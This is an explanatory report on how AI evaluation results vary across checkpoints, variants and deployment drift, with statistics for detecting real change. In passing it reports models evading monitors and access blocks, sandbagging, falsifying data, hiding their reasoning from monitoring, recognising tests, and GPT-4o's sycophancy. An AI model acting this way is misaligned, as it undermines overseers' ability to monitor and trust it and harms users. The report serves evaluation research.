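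Training also involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights and the order of the data. A number called the random seed determines these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different models even if everything else is the same.

To measure how much results vary between training runs, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions. The sampling error from using 1,000 questions was about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The project had previously drawn conclusions from differences too small to distinguish from that variation.

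*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that process images and video, ran one model three times with different seeds and found a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper calls the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty. This seems to be the opposite result because the seeds affected only how a finished model generated its answers, at temperature 0, where little randomness remains. A reader told that a benchmark has low "seed variance" therefore needs to know whether the evaluator retrained the model or only reran it.

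Repeated training runs are expensive, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to measure benchmark noise. They trained ten models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that were noisy across these runs also tended to be noisy across the final checkpoints of a single run, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. A developer can therefore identify the noisiest benchmarks from a single run. However, the correlation doesn't show that noise between runs is as large as noise between checkpoints. The study also mostly covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in models with at most 32 billion parameters. The later stages that shape a model's safety behaviour may be more or less noisy.

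How large a difference must be to count also varies. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of splitting text into tokens, uses two thresholds. For overall results, the difference between two runs must be about twice the standard deviation of differences between runs that vary only in their seed. This is about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single run's score, because both runs contribute noise. For individual languages, the difference only has to exceed one standard deviation of a single run's score. If the noise is normally distributed, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than that 48% of the time.

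Seed noise matters when a developer tests one model, changes the training recipe in response, and repeats the final stage of training. The released model then comes from a new run, and the two models will differ somewhat by chance even if the recipe change had no effect. Seed noise doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to describe the weights that users will get.

### Systematic changes during training

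Averaging can't remove a trend across checkpoints. Developers continue training to change the model, so an early checkpoint may be consistently less capable than the final one, and it may be more or less safe.

OpenAI measured some of these changes in Astra. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, Astra became better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. OpenAI considers this undesirable because people use that reasoning to monitor the model. An evaluator who tested only an early checkpoint would therefore have overestimated how easy the final model is to monitor. Astra also reasoned slightly more often about how people grade or monitor it, though the increase varied between datasets.

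A change in evaluation awareness (whether a model recognises that someone is testing it) can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of the tests it does. If it recognises 10% of tests early in training and 50% at the end, its measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 4.5% to 2.5%, even though its behaviour in the tests it doesn't recognise hasn't changed. In this case, testing the final checkpoint measures the weights that will be used, but shows how the model behaves in use less accurately than testing the early one.

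### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one checkpoint of the model and later received a newer one. AISI's tests included two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

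In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the first checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. It never completed the other range, "Cooling Tower". In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the newer checkpoint completed both:

| Range | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Fisher's exact test |
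|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | p = 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | p = 0.21 |

The p-values are not AISI's. The one for Cooling Tower assumes that the first checkpoint had ten attempts there too.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability, called the p-value, of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoints are equally good. On The Last Ones, the newer checkpoint succeeded 6 times and the older one 3 times, out of 20 attempts in total. There are 167,960 ways to distribute 9 successes among 20 attempts, and the checkpoints' totals differ by at least three in 62,120 of them, so the p-value is 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to the older one's 3 to bring the p-value below 0.05. Combining both ranges, while still comparing the checkpoints only within each range, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

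Ten attempts are too few to measure such a difference well. On The Last Ones, the usual 95% interval for the gap ranges from the newer checkpoint doing 12 points worse to it doing 72 points better. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of a significant result. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so this could take over 4 billion tokens for each checkpoint.

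Other evidence makes a real improvement likely. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early checkpoint was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger and about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). The index includes AISI's ranges, so it isn't fully independent of AISI's results, but most of its data come from elsewhere.

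The mix-up between the versions affected a public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some people concluded that it had, because Mythos Preview did no better than GPT-5.5 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that they weren't necessarily wrong, because some of those results came from the early checkpoint. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy for both models to show a difference. AISI concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later iterations of the same model, even without a new release.

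### What testers get before a release

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, differ in how precisely they identify the version tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic says that results come from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it specifies otherwise. For catastrophic risks, it tests several snapshots during training and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

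The automated tests on chemical and biological weapons also included a "helpful-only" version of Opus 5, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic reports the highest score from any version on each test, because it wants to estimate the most the model could do. This will usually overstate the typical snapshot's score, but overestimating is the more sensible error when testing against a danger threshold.

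Pooling results from several snapshots can reveal a behavior that appears in any of them, but the pooled rate doesn't measure how often any one snapshot shows it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture of the final snapshot, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained ones. If a quarter of the transcripts came from the final snapshot and only that snapshot sandbagged, in 8% of cases, the pooled rate would be 2%.

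Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, and could see the model's reasoning on only two of those days. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sampling error on Astra's 0.17% is tiny, but Apollo does not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment, because the testing period was so short and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was in a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest.

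The version of an older model used for comparison can also change. OpenAI warns that the scores for older models in Astra's system card may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at their launch. Comparing Sol's score from its own card with Astra's score from Astra's card may therefore not reproduce OpenAI's comparison.

If developers run a test on every checkpoint and adjust the training until the model passes, the final score will probably be better than the model's behaviour in situations they didn't test. OpenAI avoided this problem with two of its tests by building them after Astra's training had ended. In one, a safety monitor had just blocked an action, and Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs while Astra never did. In the other, the model ran into a barrier such as an access error, and Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

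### The Llama 4 variant on LMArena

Sometimes the tested model is a separate variant of the released one rather than an earlier version. LMArena rates models using votes from visitors, who compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Meta entered a variant of Llama 4 Maverick there before releasing Maverick in April 2025.

The launch announcement advertised a rating of 1417 and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". LMArena later identified this version as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a model customised for human preference. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both the announcement and LMArena's statement on his blog. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. In these, the variant consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4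 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena then tested the version that people could download. A user's post of 11 April, reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, showed it in 32nd place. AI News reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A rank can exaggerate a gap when many models have similar ratings, but the advertised rating didn't describe the released model.

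Both Meta's announcement and the model's name included the word "experimental", so the difference was not completely hidden. As heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised models at the time. LMArena changed its policies in response and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

### Carrying an early result to the final model

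An evaluator who has results only for an early checkpoint needs a reason to think they still apply to the final model. It helps if the developer describes the checkpoint as "near-final", but the evidence is stronger if the developer also states what training came afterwards and how both versions scored on the same tests.

The evaluator can check this directly by running the final model on a random part of the original test. They can then use the same difference estimator as for AI judges, with the early checkpoint's results in place of the judge's labels. It estimates the final model's failure rate by taking the early checkpoint's failure rate on the whole test and adding the change from the early checkpoint to the final model on the random part.

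Suppose the hypothetical assistant's early checkpoint failed in 4.1% of 10,000 long personal conversations, which people labelled at great expense. The developer can afford to have the final model's replies labelled for only 2,000 of them. The early checkpoint failed in 80 of these 2,000. The final model handles 20 of those 80 correctly but fails in 10 of the other 1,920, so its failure rate in the sample is 0.5 percentage points lower. The estimate for the final model is 4.1% − 0.5% = 3.6%, with a standard error of about 0.31 points. Using only the final model's 2,000 results would give 3.5% with a standard error of 0.41 points, so including the early results makes the estimate more precise.

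The early results are less useful if more outcomes change between the early checkpoint and the final model. Without a tuning factor, they help only if fewer conversations change outcome than end in failure with the final model. Randomness in the replies alone can cause too many changes. If every conversation has a 4% chance of failure each time, running the same checkpoint twice would change the outcome in 7.7% of conversations, more than the 4% that fail. The evaluator would then do better to use only the new results.

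Sometimes a score is so far from any threshold that a rough comparison is enough. On a set of virology questions, Opus 5 scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. Checkpoint noise could not plausibly account for that gap. On one of two longer virology tasks, however, it scored 0.802 against a threshold of 0.80. This was the highest score from several versions, so another snapshot could easily have scored below the threshold.

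If a capability usually grows with training, an early checkpoint that already has a dangerous skill is good evidence that the final model has it too, while an early failure is weak evidence that the final model lacks it. This reasoning doesn't work as well for safety, since later training can make a model more careful in one situation and less careful in another.

The rerun also has to include the kinds of input that the later training could have affected. Suppose the last stage of training taught the assistant to use its memory of the user. Rerunning 2,000 short chats might show no change even if the failure rate in long personal conversations had doubled from 4% to 8%, raising the overall rate from 0.43% to 0.63%.

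## How a deployed system changes after the test

Even a test of the final checkpoint, run with the settings that users get, measures a product only as it was on the day of the test. Providers keep changing their products after release, sometimes without telling anyone, and people change how they use those products.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) divides the changes that providers make into two kinds. In version drift, a model's name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name. Customers and users cause other changes that fit neither term.

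| What changes | Who changes it | Kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind a name | Provider | Product drift |
| System prompt | Provider | Version drift |
| Safety filters | Provider | Version drift |
| Serving software and hardware | Provider | Version drift |
| Tools | Provider, or whoever runs the tool | Version drift if the provider changes them |
| Weights after a customer's own fine-tuning | Customer | Neither |
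| What people ask | Users | Neither |

All but the last of these affect $q_v(x)$, the probability that the system fails on a given input. The last, a change in what people ask, affects $p_t(x)$, each input's share of use.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-4o" referred to several sets of weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in the model's first year, each with new post-training (the later training that shapes how a model responds).

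One update to GPT-4o, which reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a quick fix, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In under a week, people who chose GPT-4o got the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and then the old model again. An evaluator who tested GPT-4o on Saturday 26 April would have described a version that was available for about three days.

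Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared inputs, in areas such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm users with no bad intent. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Adding more prompts to these tests would not have helped, because they did not measure the behaviour that changed.

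OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version. This makes the inputs realistic, since they come from real users. OpenAI compared the versions by users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the product, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. But people often like being agreed with, so a sycophantic model can do well on all of these measures. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly measured whether the model had improved at something it had just been trained to do. Testing more users would have produced the same misleading result with greater precision.

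In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user may enjoy one flattering answer but be worse off after a month of flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the test results and user ratings were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It also suspects that several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including the new reward and better use of memory, together caused the problem. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such an interaction. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but it had no measure of sycophancy.

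Outside evaluators had little reason to repeat their tests that week. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

### A new safety filter on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, US export controls led the company to suspend access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the original safeguards and that the new classifier blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

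Facchini classifies this as version drift because Fable 5's weights stayed the same. For a blocked request, though, the effect is closer to product drift, since the customer asks one model and gets an answer from another. An evaluator has to decide how to count those answers.

Suppose a test contains 100 debugging tasks, of which the filter sends 20 to the older model. The new model solves 80% of the tasks it receives and the older one solves 60%, so customers get 64 + 12 = 76 correct solutions. An evaluator who counts every rerouted task as a failure reports 64%, and one who leaves those tasks out reports 80%. If the new model solved 80% of all the tasks before the filter was added, the first evaluator's result would look like a large loss of ability, even though the model had not changed. For someone deciding whether to buy the product, 76% is the right number.

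An evaluator can make this choice only if rerouting is visible. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that one of Fable 5's original safeguards, aimed at people who might use its answers to train a competing model, took effect without notifying users. Anthropic apologised on 11 June and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from then on. Before that, a tester who got an odd answer could not tell whether it came from the model or the safeguard.

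### Serving software, tools and fine-tuning

Providers also change the software and hardware that run a model. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model.

One possible cause is rounding. Two kinds of chip may add the same numbers in a different order and round the results differently, which slightly changes the probability of each next token. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick a different one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. These differences mostly add noise. A bug or a switch to lower numerical precision can do more harm because it may push many answers in the same direction.

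Some products also route conversations among several models. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a router to move particularly sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. If the provider changes when the router switches models, the failure rate in long personal conversations could change even if the models stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues add that outsiders cannot test the router automatically at scale.

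A tool such as web search can change a system's answers even if the provider changes nothing. Vasilyev lists web search among the possible reasons for drift because it exposes a chatbot to new events and shifts in public opinion. In that study, though, the same chatbot's judgments a month apart differed less than the judgments of different chatbots.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which changes its weights. The provider's published test results then describe a different model. Fine-tuning on one task can also change how the model behaves on others, so testing only that task may not be enough. A company that fine-tunes a model on its support conversations should therefore repeat the safety tests as well as check that the model handles support better.

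### How users change

After the sycophancy update, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. OpenAI had not focused on this use in its testing. Even a test that perfectly matched the previous year's traffic would have given personal advice too little weight.

The direction of such changes differs between products. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* reports that on Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, the number of user messages per conversation and the complexity of those messages both rose by about half over the study period, and users increasingly attempted more complex tasks. WildChat showed no such rise in message count or complexity, and the share of its conversations about gathering information fell from 22.7% to 11.3%. An evaluator who used either product's trends to forecast the other's traffic would have been wrong.

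Individual users change too. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over successive sessions with a chatbot and found that they came to report feeling closer to it and disclosed more about themselves. The study can't show whether the closeness caused the disclosure. Either way, a test with first-time users may include too few of the very personal conversations that experienced users have.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

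In the best-known early study of drift, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. In the most widely quoted results, repeated in a blog post by the software company Nanonets, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

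Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this confused a change in behaviour with a loss of capability. For example, Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* explains that the June version had begun adding descriptions to its code, which were accurate but could stop it from running. TAIRC's *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* notes that the code did better once someone corrected the formatting.

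The result for prime numbers is also ambiguous. On a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A fall to about 50% can therefore mean that the model has stopped working through the problem and started giving a default answer. Scientific American reports that the June version was less likely to explain its answers, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

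Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is right about capability, but the change still mattered to customers. Company software that ran GPT-4's code automatically failed much more often in June, even if better instructions could have prevented this. The 10% is a fair estimate of how often unedited code ran, but not of how well GPT-4 could program.

The differences were also too large to dismiss as random variation between answers. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. The models are long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly as an early warning that a result for one version may not hold for the next.

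### A reversal in two months

Kirgis and colleagues found a much larger change in the API version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides for testing ChatGPT's behaviour. As well as comparing the API with the app, they compared their own API tests from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench results from mid-August, shortly after GPT-5's launch. Spiral-Bench is a benchmark that uses the same kind of simulated user. They used only the 14 opening prompts common to both tests, and GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations.

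In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour (such as encouraging a delusion) as protective behaviour (such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help). In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A description of GPT-5 based on the August result would have been badly wrong within two months.

Different teams produced the two sets of results, so a difference in how they ran the test could explain the reversal. This is less likely because GPT-4o's results were about the same both times, and most such differences would have affected both models. With only 14 conversations per model, the exact ratios are uncertain, but chance seems unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

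Kirgis and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that the behaviour changed while the version stayed the same. They used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which OpenAI can switch to a newer model at any time, as Kaplan points out. The reversal could therefore be ordinary product drift, perhaps from an update meant to fix this problem. The reversal is still a serious concern for evaluators, because OpenAI offers this name so that people can test how ChatGPT behaves.

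### The same test over thirteen months

Facchini ran the longest and most carefully documented of these comparisons. Models acted as venture capital investors and decided whether to fund a startup and how much to invest. The founders differed only in their names and universities, which signalled gender, origin and education. Each run tested one model on 216 founder profiles, 25 times each, for a total of 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in all.

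By September 2026, three of the four original models were no longer available in the way Facchini had first used them. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn a DeepSeek model from its standard service. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still worked under its original name. It was a pinned version, with a dated name that OpenAI says will keep referring to the same model.

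The table shows some of the biases in GPT-4.1's investments on each date. Each number is the difference between two groups' average investments, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. A positive number means the first group got more.

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite vs other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women vs men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
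| French vs white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese vs US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British vs US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth in a year, and the preference for French names disappeared. A joint test for change in all nine biases in the study gives a p-value of 0.005. No individual change is significant once Facchini allows for the small number of founder names and for testing nine biases at once. The study therefore provides good evidence that something changed between the two Septembers, but weaker evidence about which biases did.

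The direction of the main bias was very stable across all the models and dates. All 16 runs with the original pitch favoured founders from elite universities. In October 2026, Facchini tried six pitches with each of six models and found a statistically significant preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The size and form of the bias varied much more. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. If unfunded founders are counted as receiving nothing, the average gap grew from about €31,000 to €75,000. An auditor who looked only at funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds.

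The choice of measure can create an apparent change, as Mistral's models show. The standardised bias rose from 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros fell slightly, from about 24,000 to 20,000. The new model's investments varied much less, so a similar gap became larger relative to the standard deviation. Whether bias increased depends on whether the auditor cares about the gap in euros or about how strongly education predicts the amount invested.

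Two models also changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year, though their names stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. Sol's preference had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of its September run, so Facchini attributes the later fall to general instability. Claude's rise is harder to explain. In its October run, the first 5 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18, which suggests that something about the service changed partway through. Facchini repeated each run only once, which is too few to tell a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs.

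The study has other limits. It covers one kind of decision, and three of the four comparisons between an old model and its successor also span a year. A preference for elite universities may be unusually persistent, since models from different companies learn from similar text. A failure that comes from one model's training could disappear in the next version.

### What providers promise

Facchini also examined what six providers promise about their model names, using 43 passages from their documentation and contracts. The table shows how much notice they give before retiring a generally available model.

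| Company | Stated notice | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice stated in their policies. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes. The notice periods are in documentation that the companies can edit.

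Four of the companies offer pinned versions. Anthropic makes the firmest promise, but it doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. Pinning therefore protects an evaluator from most product drift but very little version drift.

A provider can also redirect an older model's name to a newer model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the response doesn't show it. Someone who tested "Gemini 3.7 Flash" in September and again in November would have compared two different models. When Facchini tested both under their own names, the preference for elite founders was 0.41 in the older model and 0.61 in the newer one.

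One person classified the passages with help from a language model, so another reader might have classified some of them differently. The companies' private contracts with large customers may contain stronger promises.

### Claims of drift in pinned versions

If a pinned version gives different results on two dates, an outside observer can rarely say why. The provider may have changed the serving software or quietly replaced the weights, or the change may have been in the observer's own software or an intermediary that passes requests to the provider. Facchini could rule out one of these explanations for GPT-4.1, because the saved prompt files from 2025 and 2026 are byte-for-byte identical. But the 2025 run did not record which model the service reported using, and no billing record for it survives. Facchini therefore claims only that the answers under that name changed.

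Smaller studies sometimes claim much more. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used a pinned version of GPT-4o to judge another model's answers. That model tried different ways of answering and gradually favoured those that GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how much learning on one kind of task affected what the model then learned on another. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May 2026, averaging 1.18, but exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that a silent update to GPT-4o is "the only plausible explanation".

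A simpler explanation for the exact zeros is a temporary technical fault, which seems more likely than OpenAI changing the model and then changing it back. The strategies were chosen partly at random, so even a judge with no preferences would usually produce small differences between runs. Exact zeros in every run suggest that the second model wasn't learning at all, which could happen if the software failed to read GPT-4o's verdicts. Liu excludes another GPT-4o result, in which accuracy was zero, as a data artefact. The effect came back at full strength when Liu repeated the test on 27 June.

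Liu also reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, which could have sent the requests to a different model. Liu lists a repeat of the test through OpenAI's official API as completed in one passage, but says in another that it was not attempted. The study is a reasonable warning to check an AI judge regularly, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI changed a pinned model.

Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty with open-weight models, since they can keep the files and rerun an old version. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Moving Target* to audit three successive generations of four open model families. They point out that developers often reuse the same trustworthiness score for successive checkpoints without saying when it was measured. With open weights, another researcher can check whether the score still holds.

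If only the provider can run a model, evidence about its past behaviour has to come from records made at the time. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends asking models the same wide range of questions every day or week and storing the answers, partly to discover changes that companies don't disclose. Without such an archive, researchers cannot later find out what a chatbot was telling voters before an election.

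## Telling a real change from noise

A model that answers partly at random gives slightly different results each time, so an archive of its daily answers will always show differences. An evaluator can measure how large these differences are with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged system.

### Null tests and known doses

Kaplan made the null test the first step of a procedure for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. In each of 40 configurations of two small models, the model answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points even though the model was the same. In 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, so someone who ran only that comparison would have reported a change that never happened.

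A null test measures noise only from sources that vary between its samples. Two samples from the same server on the same afternoon can't show how much results vary between servers or days. An evaluator who wants to compare March with June should therefore repeat the test on several days in March first.

A test that never detects anything would also pass a null test, so Kaplan's second step was to create changes of known size, using the models trained on different shares of harmful medical advice. With reasoning off, the self-interest test clearly detected the model whose training answers were 50% harmful. It did not reliably detect the 25% model, although that model did give some harmful medical advice.

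The third step is to find out where the noise comes from. When the AI judge labelled the same 600 replies again, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. In the main self-interest comparisons, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness for 73% to 96%. Asking more questions would therefore have made the results much more precise, but a better judge would have helped only a little.

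Kaplan then calculated the smallest true change that each comparison would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. (A result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a true change of 2.8 standard errors produces such a result in 80% of tests.) The table gives these minimum detectable changes in percentage points for comparisons that found little or no change.

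| Test | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 2.5–3.2 | 6.5–8.0 | 8.3–10.8 |
| Acceptance of oversight | 5.2–5.7 | 8.6–8.7 | 7.6–11.3 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 11.1–14.7 | 21.7–23.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

The first two tests have 30 questions, each in six wordings, and the third has 35 questions in one wording. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions. With reasoning on, Qwen gives the acceptable self-interest answer about 95% of the time, so its results vary less and smaller changes are easier to detect.

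If a comparison finds no change, the evaluator should say how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, that range was about 3 points either way for the model trained on 75% harmful answers. "No change larger than 3 points" is much more useful than "no significant change", though the 3-point limit applies only with reasoning on.

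Changes in rare failures take far more data to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. By the same formula, if the hypothetical assistant's failure rate doubled from 0.43% to 0.86%, an evaluator would need about 5,400 random conversations from each version to detect the change. Detecting a rise of a tenth, to 0.47%, would take about 380,000 conversations from each.

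A single overall score can hide a large change in one behaviour. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's model trained entirely on harmful advice scored 2.6 points lower overall across seven kinds of behaviour, which was within the noise, but about 18 points lower on self-interest. Testing each behaviour separately would reveal such a change but also produce more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The largest of many changes also tends to be an overestimate. When Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions and tested again, the drop was 12 points.

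### Comparing versions on the same prompts

An evaluator can greatly reduce the noise in a comparison by giving both versions the same prompts. If version A and version B each answer $n$ prompts, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two versions' results, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results on the same prompt. If each version gets a separate random set of prompts, $\rho$ is zero.

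Suppose the old version handles 80% of 1,000 prompts correctly and the new one 78%. If each version answers different prompts, the difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be chance. If both answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error is 1.0 points, and the fall is about two standard errors. Getting the same precision with separate prompts would take about 3,300 prompts for each version.

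The gain from pairing is easier to see in the counts. A correlation of 0.7 here means that the new version fails on 60 prompts the old one handled and handles 40 that the old one failed. The other 900 have the same outcome both times, so they don't help show which version is better. If each changed prompt were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 60–40 would be 0.057. This is the exact p-value, so even with pairing the evidence for a decline is borderline.

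Pairing helps less if the same prompt often gives different results by chance. If each long personal conversation has the same 4% chance of failure every time, the correlation between paired results is zero and pairing doesn't help.

Related prompts still form clusters in a paired comparison. Kaplan compared the two models on each wording of a question, but accounted for the clusters by resampling whole questions to calculate intervals.

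### The same prompts, fresh prompts or a mix

Reusing the same prompts every month best measures changes in the system, while drawing fresh ones from recent traffic best measures what users currently encounter. A rotating design replaces some of the prompts each time, so every test shares some prompts with the one before it.

The table gives each design's standard error, in percentage points, for two monthly tests of 1,000 prompts each. The figures are for a success rate near 80%, a correlation of 0.7 between months on the same prompt, and no change in the kinds of things people ask.

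| Design | Change between months | Current month | Average of both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts | 0.98 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Fresh prompts | 1.79 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| Half replaced | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

When half the prompts are replaced, the evaluator can give the repeated prompts about three quarters of the weight in estimating change and get most of the benefit of pairing. The estimate for the current month is also slightly better than in either of the other designs. If the repeated half was easier than average last month, it is probably still easier now, and the evaluator can use last month's results to correct for that.

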